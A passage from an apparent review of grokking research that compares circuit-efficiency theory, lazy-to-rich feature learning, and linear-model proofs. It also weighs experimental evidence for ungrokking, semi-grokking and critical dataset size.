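A task may have no reachable D_crit if it has so few possible questions that memorising all of them takes smaller weights than computing the rule. D_crit can also differ between tasks, because a generalising circuit for a larger modulus has more numbers to represent. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 10% of the sums modulo 401, about 16,000 examples, the networks memorised them and never generalised. For a modulus of 113, fewer than 4,000 examples had been enough for networks to generalise. Even on one task, D_crit should vary between runs, because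 different starting weights lead to different key frequencies, and some sets of frequencies need smaller weights than others.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 weights, treats D_crit as the mechanism behind a measured threshold in the share of examples a network needs to see. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) refines the idea with transformers that learn to combine two facts into a third. A memorising circuit has to store every combination separately, while a generalising circuit never needs to store more than twice the number of basic facts, so their relative efficiency depends on the ratio of combinations to basic facts. Adding more of both in the same proportion doesn't change that ratio, and it didn't speed up grokking in these experiments. In modular addition, the number of examples does matter, because the rule stays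 the same while the list to memorise gets longer.

### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and reported that their experiments confirmed all of them. Some of the predictions follow from the theory more strongly than others.

The theory's most direct prediction is that, for logits of a given size, a memorising circuit needs a larger norm as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit does not. This mostly restates the argument for D_crit, so the theory would be hard to defend if the prediction were false. The part about memorising is less informative than the part about generalising, because almost any account would predict that memorising more examples takes more storage.

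The next prediction is ungrokking. If a network that has grokked on a large training set continues training on a subset smaller than D_crit, the memorising circuit becomes the more efficient one, so the network should gradually shift back to memorised answers and lose its test accuracy. Across subsets of different sizes, final test accuracy should fall sharply around D_crit instead of declining steadily. In the lookup-table model, accuracy drops from 100% to zero as soon as w_M exceeds w_G.

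Ungrokking follows fairly firmly from the theory, as long as D_crit exists and gradient descent can get from the generalising circuit to the memorising one. The second condition is easier to meet than in grokking, because networks learn to memorise quickly. Predicting a sharp fall in test accuracy requires a further assumption, that there are no circuits between pure memorising and the full rule. A series of intermediate circuits, each correct on more questions than the last, could produce a gradual decline. The theory also gives no number for D_crit, as Varma acknowledged to AXRP, so it can't predict the dataset size at which the fall happens.

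Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is more surprising because the researchers only remove training examples, and the network could still answer all the remaining ones correctly with the rule it already has. Shah argued that this makes ungrokking hard to explain if grokking consists only of forming a good representation, since a grokked network already has one. The random-walk account also gives no reason why removing examples should make a network stop using the rule.

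The third prediction is that the strength of weight decay should not affect D_crit or the final accuracy after ungrokking. Doubling the decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the same circuit still has the smaller penalty. Only the time the network takes to reach its final accuracy should change. This conflicts with Nanda and colleagues' explanation of their networks for a modulus of 53, in which stronger decay made the rule preferable. According to Varma and colleagues' theory, raising the strength from 1 to 5 could only have sped up a change that would have happened anyway if training had continued beyond 40,000 epochs.

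This prediction may fail because stronger decay makes a network settle at smaller logits, and the comparison between the circuits might come out differently at different logit sizes. The theorem avoids this problem because its power law keeps the circuits' relative efficiency the same at every scale, but the team's own measurements cast doubt on that law. Decay can also be so strong that the best solution contains no working circuit. The prediction therefore applies to moderate decay strengths, and it requires the ratio between the two circuits' parameter norms to stay roughly constant as the logits grow.

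The theory permits the last prediction, semi-grokking, but does not imply it. Suppose a network trains from scratch on a dataset close to D_crit in size. If κ is 2 or more, the network should end up with a single circuit and either grok fully or not at all. If κ is below 2, it should end up with a mixture of two circuits of similar strength. The memorising circuit would still come first, so test accuracy would rise late, as in ordinary grokking, but stop at a middling level.

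Even in the second case, the lookup tables cannot produce partial test accuracy. Each has the same strength on every question, so a mixture of them gets the test questions either all right or all wrong. Accuracy can stop at 50% only if the generalising circuit outweighs the memorising one on some questions and not on others. Varma told AXRP that this happens in real networks, whose generalising circuits are more confident on some questions than others. Failing to find semi-grokking would therefore have been only weak evidence against the theory, and finding it is mainly evidence that circuits can coexist as described in the case of κ below 2.

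### What the theory leaves unexplained

The theory gives a reason why the network switches from memorising to using the rule, but it assumes that the generalising circuit develops slowly at first. Varma and colleagues list the cause of this slow start among the open questions.

Varma's best guess, given on AXRP, is that a generalising circuit has several parts that are useful only together. A network can memorise each answer independently of the others, so each small improvement reduces the loss immediately. In a circuit with two parts, the gradient on each depends on how well the other already works. Both therefore grow slowly at first and then faster, a pattern the team imitated with w = uv.

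Nanda and colleagues had made a similar suggestion, using the example of a transformer that learns to continue repeated sequences of random symbols. One attention head records which symbol came before each position, and another uses that record to find what comes next. Neither head reduces the loss without the other, so the network can't have learned one because it was useful alone and added the other later. They thought it most likely that a randomly initialised network already contains weak versions of many circuits. Training strengthens the useful ones slightly but consistently, and their growth accelerates as their parts improve. This explanation is plausible and fits the early gradient signal that Barak and colleagues found in sparse parity, but it doesn't predict how long a particular circuit will take to form.

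The theory also doesn't explain why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues describe the growth as faster than exponential. Some slowing is expected because the generalising circuit's advantage shrinks near D_crit, but the theory compares end states and contains no formula for the time between them. Truong and colleagues make the same distinction and present their delay formulas as complementary to the theory. In their account, circuit efficiency determines which solution the network ends up with, and their own work addresses how long the change takes.

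*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law to the time to grok in 297 runs that grokked. This time depended more steeply on the share of the data used for training than on any other setting. It was also proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −0.64, so ten times the decay shortened the time to grok by a factor of about 4.4. The paper attributes the effect of the training share to extra examples, which strengthen the signal for the generalising circuit and reduce the memorising circuit's advantage. However, a power law rises more gently than the growth that Varma and colleagues describe. The fit also excludes every run that failed to grok, and these probably include the runs closest to D_crit, where the delay should be longest.

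## The view that the delay comes from late feature learning

The circuit-efficiency theory assumes that the general solution develops slowly but doesn't explain why. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A network's features are the quantities it computes internally from its input, such as the waves in a modular addition network. Kumar and colleagues suggested that a network may first fit its training set with the roughly random features it starts with, and only later change them to suit the task. If so, the delay is the time before feature learning takes effect, and grokking needs neither weight decay nor shrinking weights.

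### Fitting the data with the starting features

Suppose training moves the weights w only slightly from their starting values w₀. The network's output f for an input x is then close to a straight-line approximation:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀, x) lists, for each weight, how much the output for x would change if that weight moved slightly. In lazy training, these lists stay nearly constant, so they act as fixed features, and training changes only how much each feature contributes to the output.

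The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs look to the network. It multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

If K is large, a training step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. A lazy network's output for an unseen input therefore depends on the training examples that are similar to it under the network's starting features. With far more weights than examples, the network can usually fit any training set this way, but it generalizes only if that similarity suits the task. In modular addition, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same answer but share no input numbers, so nothing in a network's random starting weights makes them similar. In feature learning, also called the rich regime, the lists change during training, so the kernel does too.

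Very wide layers and large starting weights both make training lazier. Kumar and colleagues mostly used a more convenient method, multiplying the network's output by a number α. The weights then need to move only 1/α as far to change the output by a given amount, so a network with a large α can fit its data before its features have changed much. They also divided the learning rate by α² so that the output would initially change at the same speed for every α.

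### Learning a quadratic

Their main experiment used plain gradient descent, with no weight decay or other regularization. Each input was a list of D random numbers, and the target was ½(β · x)², where β is a fixed direction that the network had to discover. The network was

f(x) = (α/N) · Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

where the sum runs over N neurons and ε controls how well the starting features suit a quadratic target. The starting kernel gives linear functions a strength of 1/D and most quadratic ones only 2ε²/D². With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, linear functions are 200 times as strong. A lazy network would need a number of examples roughly proportional to D² to learn the target, while a network that learns features can manage with a number roughly proportional to D. Kumar and colleagues therefore expected grokking at dataset sizes between the two.

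The network grokked. Its training loss fell early while its test loss rose, and the test loss fell only later. The model is simple enough that its test loss can be split exactly into three parts, which come from a wrong overall scale, a wrong direction and a leftover linear function. The linear part caused the early rise, as the network tried to fit a quadratic with its strongest initial features. The test loss fell later as the weights turned towards the target direction β and the linear part shrank. The weight norm rose during the run.

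Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. With a very large α, the network stayed lazy and ended with a high test loss. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay, but it improved the final result because the network started with bad features and had to learn better ones. The network failed to generalize with 50 training examples and grokked with 120. With 500, the training and test losses fell together.

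In another test, the team kept the inputs and the network but replaced the target with patterns ranked by how strongly the starting kernel was biased toward them. The network learned the top pattern without delay, grokked the 70th and never generalized on the 100th. This is good evidence that the match between task and starting features matters, because the team varied it directly and kept α fixed.

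### Arithmetic, with and without weight decay

Kumar and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on addition modulo 23, again with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It reached 100% training accuracy after about 2,000 epochs and generalized after 3,000 to 4,000, while its weight norm rose. This shows that grokking doesn't require a falling norm. But the delay is tiny compared with the one in OpenAI's division run, and the training set held 90% of the table, which left only 53 sums for testing.

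Kumar and colleagues also present the rising norm as evidence against circuit efficiency. That conclusion is less secure, because they compared a trained network's norm with its norm at initialization, whereas Varma and colleagues compare the norms of two circuits that produce logits of the same size.

They then took the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, kept its AdamW optimizer and weight decay, and changed only α. At α = 0.15 grokking disappeared, and larger values made the delay longer. With α at 0.5, raising the weight decay strength from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. They think weight decay ends lazy training because it keeps changing the weights, and therefore the kernel, even after the network fits its data. According to earlier theory, the speed of this change is proportional to the decay strength, which would make the delay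 inversely proportional to decay strength.

They reinterpret the *Omnigrok* results in the same way. They argue that large starting weights cause grokking because they make training lazy, not because good solutions lie at a smaller norm. In a two-layer network, laziness depends on α multiplied by the square of the starting scale, so doubling the starting weights has about the same effect as quadrupling α. Lowering α while keeping the starting norm fixed removed the delay that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had created on images.

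The theory fits the transformer least well. The transformer's loss departed from that of the straight-line approximation early in training, yet the model still grokked much later. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the move from lazy training to feature learning is "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism". Changing α also changes how large the weights must be to produce a given logit, so with weight decay on, the effect of α need not come from laziness. The theory also gives no formula for the length of the delay.

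### Proofs of a two-stage path

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, supplied such a formula for networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. If the starting weights are s times a fixed reference size and the decay strength is λ, the change comes at about

t = ln(s)/λ

Until then, weight decay shrinks the weights but their direction hardly changes. In the networks Lyu and colleagues studied, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᴸ, where L is typically the number of layers. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction therefore changes the output enough to fit the data, and training stays lazy. Once the weights have shrunk to about the reference size, tiny changes in direction are no longer enough. The network then has to learn features, and weight decay pushes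 it towards a solution that fits the data with small weights. Lyu and colleagues proved that the switch is sharp for very large s. At 90% of the time t, for example, the network still behaves like the lazy solution, and before 110% it has reached a small-weight solution.

The formula has the same form as the one in *Omnigrok* and reconciles the two views for this kind of network. The shrinking norm determines when the change happens, and the end of lazy training explains why test performance changes.

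One of their examples was a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5% of its entries visible. The lazy solution puts 0 in every hidden cell. The training loss fell within about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million.

They also used their theory to predict that the same process should make a network worse on data that suit the lazy solution better than the later one. They built such a dataset, and the network reached 100% test accuracy, then much later fell to nearly 50%. They call this misgrokking. Unlike ungrokking, it happens without any change to the training set.

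*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) removed the need for large starting weights. It proved that when the weight decay strength λ is very small, a network first follows the path it would take without decay, until the training loss stops falling. After a time of about 1/λ, it starts to drift toward smaller weight norms among equally good solutions. Musat described the same drift, but this proof covers the path from the start of training. In one experiment, the model had to complete a 20 × 20 table built from three patterns, with half the cells visible. It first fitted the visible cells with a mixture of up to ten patterns, and then all but three faded.

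The theorem concerns training only, so it doesn't guarantee that the test loss improves. It also requires the weights to settle at finite values, which excludes cross-entropy loss on a training set that the network can fit perfectly. Kumar and colleagues' quadratic task is a counterexample to Boursier and colleagues' statement that, as far as they know, regression (predicting numbers instead of categories) can't produce grokking without weight decay. A network without weight decay stops changing once its training loss is exactly zero, but Kumar and colleagues' network learned its features while a small training loss remained.

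### Models that learn no features

Boursier and colleagues' theorem applies to linear regression, where the features are fixed from the start and training only adjusts the weight on each one. If such a model groks, late feature learning can't be the general explanation.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, when the model has more weights than training examples. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the training data can correct at most 100 independent combinations of weights. At least 900 others keep their random starting values, except that weight decay shrinks them by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. These combinations don't affect predictions on the training examples, but they make predictions on other inputs less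 accurate until they have shrunk.

For random bell-curve inputs, the number of steps before the test loss falls to a target τ is at least

ln((m − n)ν²/(8mτ))/(2.02ηλ)

where m is the number of weights, n the number of examples and ν² the variance of the starting weights. In the team's standard setting (m = 1,000, n = 100, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and τ = 0.01), this is about 12,000 steps. Their bound for the training loss comes to roughly 1,500. Cutting the decay strength to a tenth raises the first figure to about 120,000 and leaves the second unchanged. In experiments, the measured times changed with the settings much as these bounds do.

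Xu and colleagues present this as the first complete proof of grokking, covering the early fit to the training data, the long period of poor generalization and the eventual good generalization. They point out that Lyu and colleagues proved only that the network reaches a point meeting certain necessary conditions for the smallest weights, and that such a point may not be the best solution. Nobody has yet given a complete proof for the move from lazy training to feature learning.

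The bound also means that measuring how the delay depends on weight decay can't distinguish the explanations. *Omnigrok*, Lyu and colleagues' theory and ridge regression all give a delay that is inversely proportional to weight decay and depends only logarithmically on the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues had counted the dependence on weight decay as a quantitative success for their own theory, but ridge regression shows the same dependence with no features to learn.

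Linear models can even grok without weight decay. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved the equations for a linear model that learns to imitate another from random inputs. If r is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, and r is below 1, the delay is approximately

ln(1/(1 − √r))/(2η(1 − √r)²)

With 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 40 steps for 10,000 examples and about 56,000 for 1,111. When there are barely more examples than inputs, the training data hardly vary in some directions. Errors in those directions barely affect the training loss, so training corrects them slowly, but they contribute fully to the loss on new data. Late in training with 1,111 examples, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss, and both fall smoothly.

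Accuracy rises suddenly because Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if its squared error is below a chosen cut-off. Nothing special happens in the model when the loss passes that cut-off. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a solvable model that also groks without regularization, optimizer instabilities or numerical errors.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* also reports grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. In these experiments, training adjusted a few settings, such as the distance over which inputs count as similar. Gaussian processes grokked from ordinary starting values, including on a sparse parity task in which 37 of the 40 inputs were noise. Linear regression grokked only in a contrived setup, with two training points and starting weights 1,800 times as large on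 the irrelevant inputs as on the relevant one. Neither model grokked when the penalty on complexity was removed.

Grokking in Gaussian processes is a weaker objection to Kumar and colleagues than grokking in linear models. Adjusting a Gaussian process's measure of similarity is a simple version of what feature learning does to a network's kernel, while a linear model's kernel can't change.

### One curve, several causes

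Kumar and colleagues accept that some apparent grokking is an artefact of how accuracy is measured. They reran the *Omnigrok* task in which one small network learns to imitate another and found that training and test losses fell together. Test accuracy lagged only for some choices of the cut-off for counting an output as correct. The task is therefore poor evidence for any theory of grokking, including the weight-norm theory it was meant to illustrate. Modular arithmetic avoids this problem because its test loss also falls late.

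In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) showed that even a real delay can have more than one cause, using a model they could analyse almost completely. Each input contained one weak signal that determined the label and d random numbers unrelated to the label. The model gave each random number its own weight but multiplied the signal by a product of two weights, uv, which Varma and colleagues also used to make a circuit start slowly. The model quickly reached high training accuracy by fitting chance patterns in the random numbers, and learned to use the signal much later.

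With n examples and d somewhat below n, the delay without weight decay is proportional to

1/(2g(1 − d/n))

where g is the strength of the signal. In one experiment with 400 examples and 360 random numbers, the signal's contribution had to reach about 83% of its full value before test accuracy could reach 95%. Without weight decay it got there. With g = 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.001, it never did, because the decay kept the product uv too small.

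With 395 random numbers, the model could learn most of the signal and still do poorly on the test, because its weights on the random numbers were large enough to outweigh the signal. Generalization then took even longer. A plot of accuracy looks similar whether the delay comes from learning the signal or from the time the noise takes to fade.

Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the shift from lazy training to feature learning may be another case of fast and slow processes running at the same time, though they don't equate the phases of their model with this shift. Their signal is already present in the input, so the model only has to amplify it, whereas a network learning modular addition has to construct its waves from arbitrary symbols.

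That difference is a good reason not to treat all these results as one phenomenon. In every case, training corrects some errors much faster than others, and the errors it corrects slowly matter more on new data. This is enough to produce the curve, whatever the slow process is. In ridge regression it is the decay of leftover random weights, while in modular arithmetic the evidence suggests it is feature learning. Nanda and colleagues saw the waves strengthen during the plateau, and Gning and Dohmatob cite a 2024 proof by Mohamadi and colleagues that predictors with a fixed kernel face limits on modular addition. They also cite work by Mallinar and colleagues (2025) on recursive feature machines, which learn features but are not neural networks. These machines also grokked modular arithmetic, and they generalized as an orderly repeating structure emerged in their features.

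## Whether ungrokking and semi-grokking came out as predicted

Varma and colleagues tested their four predictions on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113 and report that all four came true. The evidence is good for the first three, with some qualifications, but weaker for semi-grokking, because the theory did not require it and the team may have seen only a pause before full generalisation.

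### Efficiency

To compare the two kinds of circuit, the team needed networks that contained only one kind. For memorising networks, they trained on sums with random answers, which left no rule to learn. For generalising networks, they trained on large datasets and kept only the networks in which more than 95% of the logits' strength came from waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). They varied the random starting weights, dataset size and weight decay, recorded each network's weight norm and its logit for the correct answer, and sorted the networks into six groups with similar logits.

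Within a group, memorising networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while generalising networks did not. Both trends match the prediction, but individual networks varied widely. Across all the generalising networks, a larger norm did not go with larger logits. That relationship appeared only among networks with the same starting point and dataset size that differed only in weight decay. The team attributes the variation to differences in key frequencies. The memorising networks varied even more, and some at the extremes were more efficient than generalising ones.

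Random answers probably make memorisation look less efficient than it is for real sums. Since a + b and b + a have the same answer, a network can store one answer for both, but it can't do this when the answers are random. Varma and colleagues mention the two ways of memorising in a footnote but treat the difference as unimportant. The difference shouldn't reverse the upward trend, though it could move the point at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

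### Ungrokking

To test the second and third predictions, the team trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small subset. One set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 sums, with ten starting points for each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but on the smallest subsets test accuracy fell to almost zero. This fall is more impressive because the test sums had all been in the original training set, so any leftover memory of them would have helped the network.

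The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the subset size at which accuracy fell, and the curves of final accuracy against subset size nearly coincided for different strengths. This counts against Nanda and colleagues' view that stronger decay made the rule preferable in their modulus-53 networks. However, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) found in *To Grok or Not to Grok* that under very strong decay some networks generalised and then lost their accuracy on both training and test data, because their weights shrank towards zero.

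Varma and colleagues repeated the ungrokking test on nine more tasks involving modular arithmetic and permutation groups. In many cases test accuracy fell below 100%, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the threshold did not depend on weight decay. The exceptions are hard to interpret because each network trained on its subset for 100,000 steps, which may not have been enough, and because the theory gives no value for D_crit. A task on which accuracy stays high therefore contradicts the theory only if someone also shows that memorising the subset would have taken smaller weights than generalising.

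On addition, the fall is steep but more gradual than predicted. The paper's main text describes a sharp transition, but its appendix describes a smooth relationship between subset size and final accuracy, with some networks ending at about 70% on 800 to 1,000 examples.

Ungrokking is the theory's best result, because Varma and colleagues predicted this surprising effect before finding it, and the prediction held on more than one task. But circuits aren't the only possible explanation. Musat, and Boursier and colleagues, describe weight decay as pushing a network towards the smallest weights that fit its training data. On a small enough subset, those weights should be ones that memorise the examples, and moderate changes in decay should alter only how fast the network reaches them. We would therefore expect ungrokking on their accounts too.

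As of late 2026, no other group appears to have published a rerun of the ungrokking experiment. Several papers cite the result, and some use "ungrokking" for other effects.

### Semi-grokking

To look for semi-grokking, the team trained 200 networks from scratch, with ten starting points at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. These sizes were somewhat above their estimate of the typical D_crit, because training takes so much longer on smaller datasets that they could not work at D_crit itself. They relied on variation between starting points to produce a few networks whose circuits happened to be evenly matched.

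At least 6 of the 200 networks ended at a clearly middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others paused at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, some more than once, before generalising fully. In one run on 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. It then rose to 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped.

These pauses make the six cases hard to interpret. Varma and colleagues suspect that each jump came when training strengthened a new generalising circuit that was more efficient than the last but slower to learn. They guess that with more training, many of the semi-grokked networks would have grokked fully, and many of the networks that never generalised would have generalised at least partly. If they are right, most of the six networks were still changing when training ended, so they weren't the settled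 mixtures that the prediction describes. The 83% run doesn't look entirely settled either. Its test accuracy spiked several times on the way, and its training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. The team couldn't explain either behaviour.

A sequence of improving circuits also complicates the critical dataset size, D_crit, at which memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. If a network finds a more efficient generalising circuit at epoch 18 million, D_crit drops. It therefore depends on which circuits training has found so far, as well as on the task.

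### The same accuracy at two dataset sizes

A larger discrepancy appears between the two experiments. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that had already grokked fell to about 70% only when the team cut their data to between 800 and 1,000 examples. If D_crit were a fixed property of the task, both experiments should have found intermediate accuracy at about the same dataset size. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

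The training losses help explain the gap. On the same small datasets, networks that started from a grokked solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. So the networks trained from scratch had not found the best available solution, even after very long runs. Accuracy at 2,000 examples is probably middling because the rule is hard to find, and 800 to 1,000 is a better estimate of where the two circuits are equally efficient. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 examples, a network that has the rule will mostly keep it, but one that starts from scratch may not find it in a practical amount of time.

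### Should a mixture last?

The team's Theorem D.4 allows a lasting mixture of circuits only if κ, the power at which logits grow with the weights, is below 2, as it was in their simulation. Their transformers should have a κ between 4 and 6, which is too high. Information about a number passes through four sets of weights on its way to the logits (the embedding, two matrices in the attention layer and the output weights), or six if it also goes through the MLP. Doubling every weight would therefore multiply the logits by about 16 on the shorter route and 64 on the longer one, even before any change in the attention pattern.

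The two experiments together are hard to explain whether κ is below or above 2. If κ is below 2, the total loss in the theorem's model has a single lowest point. Mixtures are stable, but every network should end at the same mixture wherever it starts. If κ is above 2, training can get stuck at either pure memorising or the pure rule, so the starting point matters a great deal, but mixtures are unstable. Varma and colleagues' results seem to show both middling accuracy and a strong dependence on the starting point. Insufficient training could account for this, as could different starts leading to different circuits. Either way, the semi-grokking runs do not support the theorem as the team proved it.

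More likely, the theorem's assumptions fail in real networks. The theorem treats the circuits as fixed and requires them to give identical logits on every training example. But in a grokking run that the team picked at random, both circuits' logits rose between epochs 200 and 1,500 while the total norm fell, so the circuits were becoming more efficient. A generalising circuit is also more confident about some sums than others. A network might therefore memorise only the sums on which the rule is weak and use the rule for the rest. This could be the most efficient solution even with a high κ, and test accuracy would change gradually as the network used the rule for more of the sums.

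One measurement fits this picture. After ungrokking, the ratio between the logits that the team attributed to the rule and those it attributed to memorising rose steadily across six orders of magnitude as dataset size increased. If the contest between the circuits were winner-takes-all, the ratio should have jumped. However, the method attributes any part of the logits that looks like the right wave to the rule, even though memorising produces some of it, so the team warns that it overestimates the generalising circuit.

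Doshi and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the two kinds of circuit can exist side by side. They trained small MLPs on half of the modular addition table, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay or other regularisation, the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on the test set and also reproduced nearly all the wrong training answers. The researchers then removed neurons in order of how closely their weights followed a single wave. When they removed the least wave-like neurons first, the networks stopped reproducing the wrong answers but still did well on the test set. Removing the most wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect.

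With enough weight decay, the networks first grokked and then stopped fitting the wrong answers, so their training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 65%. This supports the claim that weight decay penalises memorising, since the networks stopped memorising even though their training error rose. It doesn't show that a semi-grokked mixture is stable. In Doshi and colleagues' experiment, the rule could not fit the false examples, so each circuit did something the other could not, whereas in semi-grokking both circuits can fit all the training data.

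*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) studies in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input. Near the threshold between memorising and generalising, small one-layer networks tended to end up doing one or the other rather than settling in between. The paper attributes this to how fast the two sub-circuits learn, since each learns more slowly once the other has reduced the loss. It leaves open whether capacity limits matter in other settings.

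### Larger networks need fewer examples

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with 2,000 to 4,000 examples, using 11 starting points for each setting. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples for nearly perfect test accuracy, and one of width 32 needed about 4,000. They call these figures critical dataset sizes and conclude that D_crit falls as networks grow.

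They added this observation to the theory rather than deriving it. The efficiency argument doesn't imply that the rule should be relatively more efficient in a wider network. Training time could also explain part of the trend. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking*, the original OpenAI paper, that networks need more and more training as the dataset shrinks, so a network that fails within a given number of steps may still be training on more data than its D_crit.

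Huang and colleagues also report semi-grokking, over a range of about 1,000 examples below each critical size. This is the closest any of the four predictions has come to independent replication. But most of their evidence is average accuracy over 11 networks, and an average of 50% could mean that half the networks grokked and half failed. Their training curve for width 32 and 3,000 examples is better evidence, because it levels off at a middling accuracy. They also use "ungrokking" misleadingly, to describe networks that memorise from scratch and never generalise. They did not take a grokked network and train it further on less data.

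Their framework did yield a new prediction, that on a small dataset test accuracy should rise, fall and rise again as networks grow, which is a form of double descent. Very small networks can't memorise everything and so have to learn part of the rule, medium-sized ones can memorise it all, and large ones grok. Their networks followed this pattern, and it became more pronounced on a harder task, (a + b)² modulo 113.

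Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, offer an explanation of the role of size that uses speed instead of efficiency. They trained transformers on half of the division table for various primes and measured how long each took to generalise. They also measured how long each took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. Memorising took about

12.07 · e^(11.1f)

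epochs, where f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the data would fill. Data that fill a tenth of the capacity take about 37 epochs to memorise, and data that fill half take about 3,100. In small networks the rule therefore comes first and there is no delay, even though the networks have enough capacity to memorise. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became the faster process, though with a systematic offset.

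Song and Ye fitted their formulas only to primes up to 139. Extrapolated further, the formulas implied that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay from all ten starting points. This result doesn't contradict the circuit-efficiency theory, which concerns where a network ends up, whereas Song and Ye predict whether there will be a delay. It does show that model size can affect grokking without changing how efficient the circuits are.

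### Generalising from 20% of the data with a teacher

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports grokking below the critical threshold. The experiment used distillation, in which one network (the student) learns partly from the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The teacher had grokked addition modulo 113, and the student had to learn addition modulo 107 from 20% of the table, or about 2,290 sums. The student generalised quickly with the teacher's help, but failed to generalise in 30,000 iterations without it.

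The two papers use "critical" in different ways, which is why this looks like a counterexample to Varma and colleagues. Singh and colleagues put the threshold at about 25% of the table because their networks did not grok within 15,000 to 30,000 iterations on that much data or less. They cite Varma and colleagues for a similar figure. Yet Varma and colleagues' own network generalised from 12% of its table after about 18 million epochs, and their grokked networks kept most of their accuracy on even less. The experiments used slightly different tasks and network sizes, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

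| Source | What happened at this size | Examples | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | Grokked networks fell to about 70% test accuracy | 800–1,000 | 6–8% |
| Varma and colleagues | A network trained from scratch reached about 70% | About 2,000 | 16% |
| Singh and colleagues | No grokking within the training limit | About 2,860 | 25% |
| Huang and colleagues | Networks of width 64 reached nearly perfect accuracy | About 3,000 | 23% |
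| Huang and colleagues | Networks of width 32 reached nearly perfect accuracy | About 4,000 | 31% |

Other papers also use the term loosely. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues called a training-set size critical when the time to generalise rose rapidly near it, and *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) applies the term to modular addition and text. These thresholds all depend on training time, but D_crit is not supposed to.

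A student that generalised below the true D_crit would not refute the theory either, because a teacher gives a probability for every possible answer, while an ordinary training example gives only the correct answer. A memorising circuit would have to store all these probabilities to match the teacher, so distillation should make memorising less efficient and lower D_crit. It is uncertain how much this contributed here, because the teacher had learned a different modulus. Singh and colleagues matched the outputs at the operator symbol, hoping to transfer something about addition in general.

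### Other ways to lose a rule

In the same paper, Singh and colleagues give an example of ordinary catastrophic forgetting. They took a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 and trained it on addition modulo 107. It learned the new task quickly and forgot the old one almost at once, unless a teacher kept supplying the old answers. The new training examples caused this forgetting, whereas forgetting in ungrokking depends on how many of the old examples remain.

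In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) describe a language model that lost a rule it had learned, although its training data did not change. They trained the model, which had 11.5 million weights, on web text and tested whether it continued phrases such as "Sue cried because" with "she" instead of "he". It scored 94% by step 925 and almost zero by step 3,500. The model still chose "he" correctly after men's names, so it had not forgotten how such sentences work, but a general preference for "he", which is more common in the text, had overridden the rule. The rule survived in all nine runs on a collection of children's stories that supported it far more often. The researchers present ungrokking as the phenomenon closest to this effect, but their study does not replicate it, because they did not reduce a dataset below a threshold or measure circuit efficiency.

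Anti-grokking is a more direct challenge, because it happens to networks that have grokked and continue training on the same data. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained an MLP on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with enlarged starting weights and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps. By 10 million steps it had fallen to about 50%, although training accuracy was still perfect. When they added a little weight decay, test accuracy dipped slightly and then stayed near its peak.

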